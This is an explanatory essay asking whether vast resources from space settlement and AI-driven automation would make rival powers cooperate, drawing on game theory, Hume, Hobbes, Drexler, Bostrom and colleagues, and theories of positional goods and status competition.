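# Would Astronomical Resources Make Cooperation Easier? Positive-Sum and Zero-Sum Competition over a Post-Scarcity Future

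## What zero-sum and positive-sum mean, and how large the resources are

People, companies and states often fight over scarce resources such as land, water, oil and trade routes, so it seems they would fight less if there were more to share. Some writers on the long-term future extend this idea to a world of far greater abundance, in which advanced automation could make most goods nearly free and settling space could give humanity thousands or trillions of times the resources it has now. Would powerful actors then find it easier to cooperate, or would they just compete for a bigger prize?

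There are three common answers to whether astronomical resources would make cooperation easier. The first, which the engineer Eric Drexler has defended, is that abundance reduces what anyone gains by taking more than a fair share, so doing so is no longer worth the risk. The second is that people also want to rank above each other, and more resources can't create more first places. The third is that rivals fear one another, and that greater wealth does little to reduce this fear and may let them build more weapons. All three answers use a few terms from economics and game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose), and rely on some rough astronomical estimates.

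### Sharing a harvest

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the others lose. Poker among friends is the usual example, since the money only moves around the table. An interaction is positive-sum when its total gains can grow, so that all sides can end up better off. For example, a farmer with too many eggs and a baker with too much bread can both gain by trading. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

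Most real situations mix zero-sum and positive-sum elements. Suppose two villages share a river. Each can dig its own ditch, or they can build a canal together and water far more land. The figures are invented and measured in tonnes of grain.

| What the villages do | Village A | Village B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digs its own ditch | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Build the canal, share evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
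| Build the canal, A keeps more | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Build the canal, B keeps more | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Build the canal, then fight over the grain | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Building the canal is positive-sum because it raises the total from six tonnes to ten. Each of the three peaceful canal rows is a Pareto improvement on separate ditches. This includes the lopsided ones, since the village with three tonnes is no worse off than before, so Pareto improvements can be quite unfair. But dividing the grain once it is in the barn is zero-sum, because the total is fixed at ten tonnes and A can get a sixth only if B gives one up.

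The two parts affect each other. If B expects A to start a fight over the harvest, B expects two tonnes instead of three and has no reason to help dig. So a quarrel about dividing a surplus can prevent the surplus from being produced. The quarrel is zero-sum only while it stays peaceful, because fighting destroys grain. Both villages would prefer an even split, or even the smaller share of a lopsided one, to the outcome in the last row.

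Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make much the same distinction in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, using the terms "efficiency" and "allocation". Efficiency covers whatever protects or enlarges the pie, and they count an outcome as inefficient if another possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. Allocation covers the distribution of wealth, status and power.

Stars fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Nobody makes them, so a treaty that splits them between two powers only divides an existing stock. But nearly all their light now goes unused into empty space, so the first party to use some of it takes nothing that anyone was using. Competition begins when a second party wants the same star.

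### What a larger share is worth

Dividing the harvest is zero-sum in grain but not necessarily in the villagers' welfare, because moving a tonne from a well-fed village to a hungry one probably helps the hungry village more than it hurts the other. Each additional unit of a resource is worth less to its owner than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

How fast the value falls off matters a great deal here. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. At the other end are linear values, on which twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist, and counts each life equally, might have linear values. Counting one unit of value for a first doubling, the two compare like this:

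| | Value added from 1 star to 2 | Value added from 1,000 stars to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 1 | 1 |
| Linear values | 1 | 1,000 |

The difference between logarithmic and linear utility is clearest in gambles, such as a war of conquest. An owner might choose between a certain half of 1,024 stars and a coin toss that leaves the winner with all of them and the loser with one. Counted in doublings above a single star, as logarithmic utility does, the half is worth 9 and the toss averages 5, since it gives either 10 or 0. An owner with logarithmic utility should therefore readily take the half. An owner with linear utility compares 512 stars with an average of 512.5 and would very slightly prefer the toss. With about a trillion stars, the case for sharing is stronger for the logarithmic owner, who compares 39 with an average of 20. The linear owner still prefers the toss,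 because its average is still half a star higher.

The logarithmic curve never goes flat, though. Going from half of the resources to all of them is always one doubling, so it is worth just as much when the total is larger. In the coin toss, a larger total helps only because the loser's share stays fixed at one star while the rest grows. The last doubling becomes worth little only if the owner has satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy.

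Bostrom and colleagues think most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth, and that typical individuals plausibly have it in power too. For example, they say most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people and a 90% chance of none. That seems right about most people, but it is an appeal to intuition, and the people who end up running states or large companies may not be typical.

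### From one star to the reachable universe

The nearest large resource is sunlight. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Sun's total output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts 2 × 10¹⁷, or about half a billionth. Humanity controls roughly 12 trillion watts on Ord's figures, so the Sun's output is some 30 trillion times present use. Reaching the "trillions" in the opening question therefore does not require leaving the solar system.

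The research group Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that harnessing all the Sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold. This assumes that raw materials do not run short first, since more energy does not automatically produce more wealth. The paper leaves open who would get the new resources, including whether a country with 60% of the world's economy would get 60% of them or nearly all.

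*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to collect this much light. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet, and launch the material into orbit around the Sun as thin mirrors and collectors. The new collectors beam power back to the mines, which then work faster, so the process grows exponentially. On the paper's assumptions, Mercury is fully dismantled in a little over 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

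The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Bostrom and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong and Sandberg, estimate that it contains 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. Even the low estimate is more than a hundred million stars for each person now alive. Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the assumed speed of the ships, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach while the ships travel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, while probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion. Ord estimates that travel at the speed of light, which no ship could quite achieve, would reach 20 billion galaxies containing 10²¹ to 10²³ stars. *A Map of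 the Universe* separately estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within Ord's range. Ships limited to a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed.

Matter falling into black holes could also supply energy. Ord notes that stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7%. If engineers could exploit that, the endowment would be much larger than a count of stars suggests. Ord treats all such figures as upper bounds and thinks it very unclear whether a civilisation could come close to them.

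These numbers rest on some large assumptions. The first is that humans can build self-replicating probes, small machines that land on an asteroid in another galaxy, build copies of themselves from what they find, and send the copies on. Nobody has built one, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature under their own control, and to automate any task that anyone can perform. They point out that an acorn, which weighs about a gram, is already a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and they settle on a replicator of 30 grams. With fusion rockets for braking, launching probes to every galaxy in range takes six hours of the Sun's output, hence their title. With a 500-tonne replicator, their upper limit, the same launch takes 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still brief next to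 the journey.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that no other intelligent civilisation exists in the observable universe. If others exist and are expanding, humanity's portion could be far smaller and would border theirs.

The star counts assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is constant. Of their assumptions, this is currently the most in doubt. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reports that recent survey data favour dark energy that changes over time, and that in one simple model fitted to those data, the expansion has about a 94% probability of eventually reversing into a collapse. That probability applies only within the model, and *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), a magazine account of the same debate, calls a collapse a remote possibility. The exact star count may not matter much for cooperation,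 because a single star already offers trillions of times what humanity uses.

### What post-scarcity would and would not bring

Post-scarcity is a condition in which material goods are so plentiful that everyone's ordinary wants can be met at trivial cost. Reaching it would take little of the endowment. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the world would have to be 50 to 75 times as rich as in 2017, or about six doublings, for 5% of its output to give every person $40,000 a year. Humanity's energy use could double nearly 45 times before it reached the output of the Sun. Energy is not the same as income, but the gap between six doublings and nearly 45 is so wide that a shortage of physical resources is unlikely to keep anyone poor in such a world.

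Whoever controls the resources would still have to hand over the 5%. "Can be met" means only that the economy has enough resources, which would be equally true if one government or company owned everything and shared none of it. Bostrom and colleagues regard that kind of concentration as a real possibility, partly because machines that replace labour would shift income from wages to the owners of capital, and capital income has always been less evenly spread than wages.

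The word "ordinary" in the definition covers food, housing, medicine and entertainment, but not a wish to own a galaxy, win an election or have the best house in town. The best house in town is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more than others. Post-scarcity could also end. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if minds can run on computers and copy themselves, a population could grow fast enough to push average income back towards subsistence.

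### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

The disagreement about abundance is partly about why people fight, and Thomas Hobbes's account in *Leviathan* (1651) is still the most useful. In chapter 13, Hobbes considers how people behave where no common power keeps them all in awe, and finds three principal causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety and glory for reputation.

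Competition begins when two people "desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy". The argument from abundance addresses this cause. If there is enough for both, they have nothing to quarrel over, at least when the thing is something like grain or sunlight.

Distrust leads to conflict in a different way. Hobbes argued that a farmer who plants and builds has to expect that others may come in force to take the farm, and that the most reasonable protection is to overpower them first. Most people would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but some enjoy conquest for its own sake and will keep expanding. Anyone who only defends against them will not last long, so the peaceful have to expand too. This reasoning applies even if the farmer is rich, and a richer farm may well be a more tempting target.

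Fights over glory require even less of a material stake. People want their companions to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" when they feel slighted.

More resources bear directly only on the first cause, though they could affect the others indirectly. Hobbes wrote that people are inclined to peace by the fear of death, the desire for the things a comfortable life requires, and the hope of getting them by work, and someone who already lives very comfortably has a lot to lose. But his own example of people who had plenty is discouraging. He wrote that kings are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns and forts on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He called this a posture of war even when nobody was fighting, because by war he meant a known readiness to fight. He also thought that it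 protected the industry of the kings' subjects, who were spared the misery of people living with no government.

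## The view that abundance makes cooperation easier

### Hume on plenty and property

The best-known philosophical version of the argument from abundance is about property. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines that nature gives everyone whatever their "most voracious appetites" could want, with no work and no risk that the supply will fail. Hume thought every other social virtue would flourish, but nobody would have come up with the idea of justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property. Dividing things up would be pointless "where every one has already more than enough", and anyone whose fruit was taken could easily pick more that was just as good.

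As evidence, Hume pointed out that people don't claim property in things they have without limit, such as air. In fertile countries with few inhabitants, they treat land in much the same way, and where land is plentiful but water is scarce, they may have property in water and none in land. He had argued earlier in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage that Libertarianism.org reprints as *Justice and Property*, that either perfect abundance or perfect generosity would make justice useless.

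Hume's example of the sea is the most useful one for thinking about space. Defenders of free navigation argued that ships do not use up the water, and Hume agreed. But he added that nobody would have opposed them if the profits of navigation had been inexhaustible too. Governments claimed exclusive control of the oceans because the trade was limited. By the same reasoning, abundant starlight settles a dispute only if the parties want starlight.

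Hume's imaginary age of plenty also goes well beyond post-scarcity, since it satisfies every wish, not just ordinary ones, and nobody in it has to work. He placed real societies between that and the desperate want of a shipwreck, where he thought the rules of property also lapse. In real societies, people get few things freely from nature but can extract a great deal "by art, labour, and industry", and property is useful because it lets them keep what they produce. Resources in space look much more like this middle case. The sunlight may be free, but somebody has to build the collectors and will want some assurance of keeping the power.

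### Space as an alternative to conquest

The space advocates of the late twentieth century thought mostly about land and minerals. Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who popularised the idea of giant orbiting habitats, expected almost unlimited new land in space to reduce territorial pressures and therefore war on Earth. Engdahl's online anthology *Space Quotes to Ponder* (2002) includes the passage. Material from Ceres, the largest asteroid, could be made into thin-hulled rotating habitats with more than 200 times the surface area of the Earth, so every country could have as much territory as if it had conquered the whole planet.

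Rick Tumlinson, who founded a venture capital firm for space companies, gives a more recent version in his Space.com essay *This time, we take it from no one*. He asks why anyone with unlimited clean energy, and machines that turn nearby rock into whatever they need, would bother taking things from someone else. He adds that settlers would live far apart in fragile habitats, which makes war unattractive. He grants that a few people want power for its own sake and have driven much of history. But he argues that they have usually needed followers who were short of comforts or angry at their governments, and that abundance would take those followers away.

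The point about followers is a good one because it suggests how abundance could restrain even a ruler it does not satisfy. The point is weaker if the ruler no longer needs followers, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite. Tumlinson does not expect a peaceful start either. He describes governments as already competing to dominate the solar system and predicts that land grabs will follow.

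Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, makes a different argument, based on what people believe about resources. In a passage from *The Case for Mars* (1996) that Engdahl also collects, he wrote that if people think the world's resources are fixed, "each person is ultimately the enemy of every other person", and each nation is the enemy of every other nation. In his view, the result at the extreme is tyranny, war and genocide. He applies this argument to oil in a recorded talk, *Economics of Interstellar Starflight*. The United States, he said, had 4% of the world's people and used 25% of its oil. He argued that Chinese leaders who thought the supply was fixed would find this intolerable, and American strategists who thought so would dread China's growth. If both believed that human creativity makes resources, they would instead welcome each other's scientists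 and engineers.

In Quillette's *Why We Should Settle Mars* (2023), Zubrin argues that Earth's resources are already infinite, because raw materials become resources only through inventions, and inventions build on one another. He admits that this is hard to believe, just as people who know no mathematics find it hard to believe that a one-centimetre line contains infinitely many points, though they readily accept it of an endless line. Space, like the endless line, would make the idea easier to accept. On this view, the greatest benefit of space would be the knowledge that nobody needs to kill for territory on Earth when people can create new worlds.

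If that is right, space settlement prevents war by changing people's minds, but Zubrin offers little evidence that it would change them. He cites Hitler's 1941 remark that the laws of existence require constant killing. The remark shows that a tyrant can use scarcity as an excuse, but not that he would have had no other excuse without it. Prometheus Unbound's *Why Space Is So Important* (2012) objects that people do not have to be enemies even if they never leave Earth, because rising prices lead them to find new sources and substitutes. It adds that settling space would not end scarcity, however plentiful resources became. Zubrin's Quillette essay also recommends space to the "free" nations because it would give them an enormous military advantage in a war with the unfree ones. That argument would probably not convince China's military that settling space makes rivalry pointless.

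The advocates also disagree with Hume about property, or at least with his picture of perfect plenty. Marshall (1999), in *Gaining a share of the final frontier*, argued that the benefits of space would go almost entirely to a few space-capable nations and their aerospace and mining companies. Zubrin replied that fish belong to whoever catches them, that nobody would go fishing if they had to give away the catch, and that space therefore needs stronger private property rights. Hume's middle case supports him, since catching fish takes work. The exchange soon became an ordinary argument about who should get what, with Marshall replying that poor people who depend on fish mostly get it from traditional local fishing, not from the large commercial fleets he thought Zubrin wanted to copy in space.

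### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler accepts that dividing up a stock of resources is zero-sum however large the stock is, but argues that the parties would still have little reason to fight over it. His argument doesn't require people's motives to change or property to be abolished. He presented it in 2018 at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and restated it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 article in his newsletter AI Prospects. He expects advanced AI to automate nearly all production, and he calls outcomes in which every party gains enormously "Paretotopia".

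He begins with two parties, A and B, who divide a fixed total. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but the temptation to be greedy is still strong, and if A takes 90% of the new total, B ends up much poorer than before. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, B ends up far richer than at the start even if A takes 90%. From A's present position, the difference between half of this wealth and 90% of it seems small compared with the difference between a decent share and nothing. Trying for 90% could provoke a conflict in which A loses everything, so A does best to aim for a division that others will regard as reasonably fair.

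"Reasonably fair" need not mean equal. Drexler told his audience that the billionaires could stay on top and build starships, while the world's poor stayed at the bottom and had "only" orbital spacecraft. He said he was serious. He also expects it to help that some desires are easy to satisfy completely and that a growing part of what people value, such as software or music, is information that any number of people can use at once.

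Nobody has tested this argument on real rivals, because none have faced such a prospect. The AI Prospects article puts normal growth in the world economy at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy takes around 12 years to grow by half and two centuries to grow a thousandfold. Politicians and generals have therefore always made decisions in something like the 50% case, where greed is fairly rewarding.

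### An even split or 90%

The following example illustrates this argument using Drexler's cases and invented numbers. Two parties hold 0.5 each. The total then grows either to 1.5 or to 1,000, and one party can accept an even split or try to take 90%. If the attempt leads to conflict, both end up with their original 0.5. Utility is logarithmic, so the value of a change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new holding to the old one. An even split of 1.5 gives each party 0.75, which is 1.5 times what it had, so the change is worth the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41.

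| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an even split | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Gain from taking 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Extra gain from grabbing | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Extra gain compared with the even-split gain | 145% | 8.5% |
| Change for the party left with 10% | −1.20 | +5.30 |
| Risk of conflict at which grabbing stops paying | 59% | 8% |

The last row compares the certain gain from an even split with the gamble of grabbing. In the smaller expansion, grabbing yields 0.99 if it succeeds and nothing if it leads to conflict. At a 59% risk of conflict, it is worth 0.41 on average, the same as the even split. In the larger expansion, the even split is worth 6.91 and a successful grab 7.50, so an 8% risk of conflict is enough to make grabbing a bad bet. This large drop supports Drexler's conclusion, because few attempts to seize 90% of the world's future wealth would carry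 less than an 8% risk of a fight.

But the extra gain from grabbing is the same in both columns, the natural logarithm of 1.8, because 90% is always 1.8 times as much as 50%. For someone with logarithmic utility, abundance only adds to what the grabber could lose, and the larger share remains just as desirable. So if one party becomes strong enough to take 90% without any risk, the thousandfold expansion gives it no reason to hold back.

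Drexler partly answers this in a footnote. He compares someone on $100,000 a year who might go up to $200,000 with the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility values the two doublings equally, but the first would motivate most people far more. He concludes that people judge outcomes from their current position, from which the second doubling looks minor. If so, grabbing becomes less attractive in itself as well as riskier. That seems true of most people's personal spending. Whether it holds for governments, or for people who already have $100 million, depends on how wants change with wealth.

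The footnote also explains why Drexler insists that the parties must face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. Someone who already has $100 million no longer judges the next doubling from the position of someone with $100,000. The example shows the same thing without relying on psychology. Suppose the thousandfold growth comes as ten doublings, the parties choose afresh at each one, and they lose only the latest doubling if they fight. If they start each time from equal holdings, grabbing is the better choice unless the risk of conflict is above 46%, at the tenth doubling as at the first. The threshold is also 46% if the parties wait until they are rich and then fight a war that destroys half of what they have. It falls to 8% only if they have the whole expansion ahead of them and would lose all of it by fighting.

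Another difficulty is that the larger expansion gives the party left with 10% less reason to resist. In the smaller expansion it has every reason to fight, because its holdings would fall from 0.5 to 0.15. In the larger one they would rise 200-fold to 100, and fighting would throw that away. A purely self-interested loser would accept, and a grabber who foresaw this might decide that a grab carries hardly any risk. So Drexler's deterrent works only if people will fight an unfair division even when they would be better off accepting it. Many people would, out of anger or fear of what the winner will demand next, but these motives have little to do with resources.

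Drexler's other condition is that the parties understand the prospect in advance. In 2018 he thought they were far from doing so, because the technologies officials found credible did not overlap at all with those he considered realistic. He therefore suggested starting with milder versions that officials could take seriously, such as very cheap solar power and widespread automation. Unofficial diplomacy could produce draft agreements, and planners could look for policies acceptable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Nobody would have to adopt these plans immediately. Drexler expected a "hard shove" from reality at some point, after which a fight over the South China Sea, for example, would look absurd and leaders would want a ready-made alternative.

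### Cornucopia and epsilon-magnanimity

Drexler writes mainly about rivals who have not yet divided the gains. Bostrom and colleagues also consider what happens if one actor ends up with nearly everything. Under the heading "cornucopia", they argue that great wealth allows a small amount of generosity to achieve a great deal.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a basic income of $40,000 a year, which would take 5% of a much richer world's output. In 2017 the same 5% would have given each person about $530. The case for the larger payment would be stronger than the case for a basic income today, which would be much less generous, would take a larger share of output and might lead many people to stop working. They note that 5% is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans were giving to charity in 2017. If output per person kept doubling about every 35 years, as it did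 over the past century, the necessary six doublings would take some 200 years, but they expect advanced AI to speed this up a great deal.

They make the same point about foreign aid. If a poor state gives away 0.1% of its output, the effect is hardly different from giving nothing. But a state might become so rich that 0.1% of its output could provide an excellent life for everyone in the world who would otherwise be poor. Giving 0.1% rather than nothing would then matter enormously, while giving 1% or 10% rather than 0.1% may not matter much, because the first 0.1% would already have paid for what people needed most.

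This last step requires satiable values, and Bostrom and colleagues restrict their claim to those. Suppose a gift of 0.1% makes a poor person's income a hundred times larger. Raising the gift to 10% makes it roughly a hundred times larger again, and with logarithmic utility the second increase is worth as much as the first. The desire for food, shelter and medicine is probably satiable, at least up to a fairly generous standard.

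They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small positive number. In one of their examples, a planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the country gets richer, the cost of restricting factory farming matters less, until even slight concern for the animals outweighs it. A planner with no concern for animals would never restrict it for their sake. So in a very rich world, whether any powerful people are completely indifferent matters more than how generous they are on average.

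Epsilon-magnanimity could make conflict less likely, because a country that expects a comfortable life under any winner has less reason to fight desperately to avoid losing. But Bostrom and colleagues apply it only to values that nobody directly opposes and that go unmet only for lack of resources. A wildlife reserve or a cathedral might qualify. If one group wants to abolish a practice that another considers sacred, no amount of resources can satisfy both.

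It also leaves the losers dependent on the winner's goodwill. In the same essay where he imagined perfect plenty, Hume described rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them. He thought humans ought to treat these creatures gently, but that the creatures would have no rights or property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or that one dominant actor could happen to be generous. In the second case, everyone else would be in the position of Hume's creatures, however well they lived.

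### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

The losers would be safer if everyone had agreed in advance that the winner would share. Bostrom and colleagues think there is a good opportunity to make such an agreement while nobody knows who will create superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans), or when and where. They borrow the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. With AI, that ignorance is partly real. Most actors would rather have a moderate gain for certain than a small chance of a vast one, so they should all want something like insurance, in which whoever wins passes on some of the gains.

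A hypothetical race shows how much even a small promise to share could help. Ten countries each have one unit of wealth and an equal chance of winning. The winner ends up with 1,024 units, which is ten doublings, and the others keep what they had. Without an agreement, each country can therefore expect one doubling on average. If they agree that the winner will divide 10% of its wealth among the other nine, each can expect about 4.3 doublings. Pooling everything and dividing it equally would raise that to 6.7, so sharing a tenth provides more than half of the possible gain.

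A country that is likely to win would also accept the modest promise more readily than full pooling. With a 90% chance of winning, it can expect nine doublings without an agreement, so it would refuse to pool everything for 6.7. The 10% promise would give it slightly more, about 9.2, because it would still get a share in the one case in ten where it loses. The promise stops being worth making only when the country is more than 96% sure of winning. This suggests that an agreement on limited sharing could last even if countries learned quite a lot about who is ahead.

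This assumes logarithmic utility. A country with linear values would gain nothing from the insurance, even if its chances were equal, because sharing does not raise the average amount it can expect to own. Everyone would also have to believe that the winner will share. Once a country has won, it is no longer uncertain about the outcome, so it no longer has the self-interested reason it had for making the promise.

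### Wars that are not about resources

The obvious objection to all of these arguments is that many wars have causes other than scarce resources. In *Review of The Case for Space, by Robert Zubrin*, the reviewer of the 2019 book agrees that abundant energy and metals would remove some reasons to fight, but points out that asteroid mining would not settle who controls Jerusalem. The reviewer can also imagine new wars over an especially valuable asteroid, or over who gets to colonise a particular part of Mars. The material argument is therefore also weaker than it looks, because some places would still be more valuable than others even if resources were abundant overall.

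Drexler accepts much of this. He believes that war began with tribes competing for land, and that this rivalry still underlies quarrels about religion, ethnicity and old grievances. But he also writes that over thousands of years these quarrels have become independent of their origin, and that the effects of resource competition would persist indefinitely even if the competition ended. His argument therefore implies only that abundance would weaken one important reason for war, not that it would stop the fighting.

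He allows that concern about relative status limits how far people's goals can align, though he thinks great wealth would ease the problem somewhat. He is less hopeful about people who want power over others, a desire he calls "problematic" and connects with the fears of weaker parties. Drexler had already explained those fears in 2018, arguing that people object to others having great wealth and security because those others tend to use both at everyone else's expense.

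The proposal therefore depends on military technology as well as on wealth. If the richer side can use its new resources to overpower the poorer one, the poorer side cannot safely accept a smaller share, even one that would make it a hundred times richer. Drexler maintains that stable defences are possible between parties with very unequal resources, so one party's resources need not threaten another. He argued in the earlier talk that truly defensive systems could also end arms races in which each side mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. But he does not make the detailed case for this in the 2024 article, and he calls the question central and in need of more investigation.

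## The view that status stays scarce however rich everyone is

Drexler's argument accounts only for how much each party owns, but many people also mind owning less than others. If an expansion in resources made everyone a thousand times richer, someone who wants to be the richest person alive would be no closer to that goal.

### Keynes's two classes of needs

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher a century later. He distinguished absolute needs, which a person feels whatever the situation of others, from relative needs, which a person feels only if meeting them would lift the person above others. He thought absolute needs might be met fairly soon, in the sense that people would prefer to put their remaining energy into something other than getting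 richer. Relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

Keynes then set relative needs aside and concluded that humanity could solve its economic problem within a hundred years if there were no important wars. He listed the determination to avoid wars among the factors that would determine how quickly this happened. So he treated peace as a condition for abundance, without arguing that abundance would produce it.

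### Hirsch on what growth cannot supply

Fred Hirsch, another economist, made relative needs the centre of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good", but he never defined the term clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, uses Hirsch's examples to reconstruct the definition as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all, at least for some time, without a loss of quality. This definition covers more than goods whose value depends on outranking others. For example, an owner can enjoy a private beach without ever thinking about the neighbours. But coastline is limited, so beaches go to the highest bidders, and a buyer's rank in wealth matters even if nobody cares about rank for its own sake.

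Hirsch contrasted the positional economy with the material economy, in which better technology keeps raising output. Once growth has provided most people with food, clothing and shelter, they start to want suburban houses, country land, leading jobs and status symbols, which growth cannot provide for everyone. So as a society gets richer, more growth can meet a smaller share of its unmet wants.

In Hirsch's account, the good can get crowded if nothing restricts access, as when people move to a suburb to be near the countryside and then another suburb cuts them off from it. If there are property rights, the price can rise, as with land for holiday homes. For leading jobs, employers can demand more qualifications, so applicants spend more years in education competing for the same number of posts. In each case people put in more effort without creating more of what they wanted, which makes the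 contest worse than zero-sum.

Hirsch also argued that people worried less about who got how much while growth was making everyone better off, but that quarrels over distribution return once people mostly want positional goods. He feared that these quarrels would "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife". Drexler, by contrast, expects that a large enough expansion of resources will make the exact division seem unimportant.

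Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected that economic growth is more than a rise in the price of scarce positional goods. That is surely right, but the argument about conflict doesn't depend on denying it. The conflict comes from what people want once their basic needs are met, and on Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch accepted that growth had widely met those needs.

### Rank, unique places and authority

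Positional goods include at least three rather different things: rank itself, unique objects and places, and authority over other people.

Rank is the simplest example of a good that stays scarce however rich everyone becomes. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add another 20 metres, and so on. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both.

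Unique objects and places, such as Old Master paintings or the best stretch of a coast, are scarce for physical or historical reasons. Abundance can help by providing substitutes. Someone who wants to live by the sea might be just as happy with an artificial sea in an orbiting habitat, and a perfect copy of a Rembrandt would satisfy someone who only wants to look at it, though not a collector who wants the original. A replica of Jerusalem would presumably not settle the competing claims to the city. Space settlement may also take a long time to make much difference. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, a review of *Deep Utopia*, suggests that in an extremely rich world confined to Earth, people could spend much of their wealth on housing.

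A person can have authority only if others are under it. According to an encyclopaedia entry on the *positional economy*, rising productivity does not make it possible for everyone to be president of the company. A larger population would allow more companies and more presidents, but it would also mean more subordinates. Hirsch thought sharing the job does not fully solve this either, because people enjoy shared leadership less than sole leadership.

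Automation does remove one reason for wanting authority. The economist Roy Harrod, whose 1958 essay influenced Hirsch, counted mansions that need many servants among the things most people could never have. Machines could do the servants' work, but the wish to have human beings obey would remain, whether for its own sake or to decide how they live.

### How a spending race works

Competition for rank can use up resources even when the competitors are friendly. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) begins with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house, giving up space to have more than their neighbours. The second is between four weeks of holiday while others get six and two weeks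 while others get one. Here, most people take the four weeks, even though others get more.

Frank's argument depends on the difference between these answers. If people care more about their relative position in housing than in leisure, each household has a reason to work longer and buy a bigger house. When they all do this, nobody moves up and everyone has less leisure. Frank compares this to two countries that spend more and more on weapons without becoming safer. He adds that if relative position mattered equally in both areas, there would be no race, because falling behind in one would cancel the appeal of getting ahead in the other.

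The race can also spread down the income scale. When the richest people build larger houses, those just below them start to see a larger house as normal, and then so do those below them. Frank reports that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase predicted by theories that ignore such comparisons. He thinks envy explains only a small part of this, because a family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a worse school.

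Kashdan and Klein object that Frank relies on a shaky assumption, that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the spending he wants to tax. The objection is important because, on Frank's own account, there is no spending race without that difference. It is less damaging for rivals who care about several kinds of rank at once. They might not overspend on any one kind, but they would still be competing for places that only one rival can have.

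Billionaires who compete to own the longest yacht are not at war and pose little danger to others, but such spending races weaken the idea that there will be plenty left over. If two rulers each want the largest monument in existence, each could use up a galaxy and still want more.

### States that want a higher place

Two countries cannot both overtake each other, even if both double their output. In a 1999 chapter, *Realism and the Present Great Power System*, the political scientist Randall Schweller applied Hirsch's reasoning to states and argued that growth can increase rivalry between great powers, as more of them compete for things like prestige and leadership.

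Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) goes further and links status to war. Drawing on psychology and sociology, he argues that people want status for its own sake, not only as a means to wealth or safety. When several major powers have similar capabilities, their ranking is unclear, so more of them feel denied the standing they deserve, and they clash over it. When one state is far ahead of the rest (unipolarity), there is less to dispute. Wohlforth concludes that a return to two or more comparable powers would make war more likely "even among great powers with little material cause to fight".

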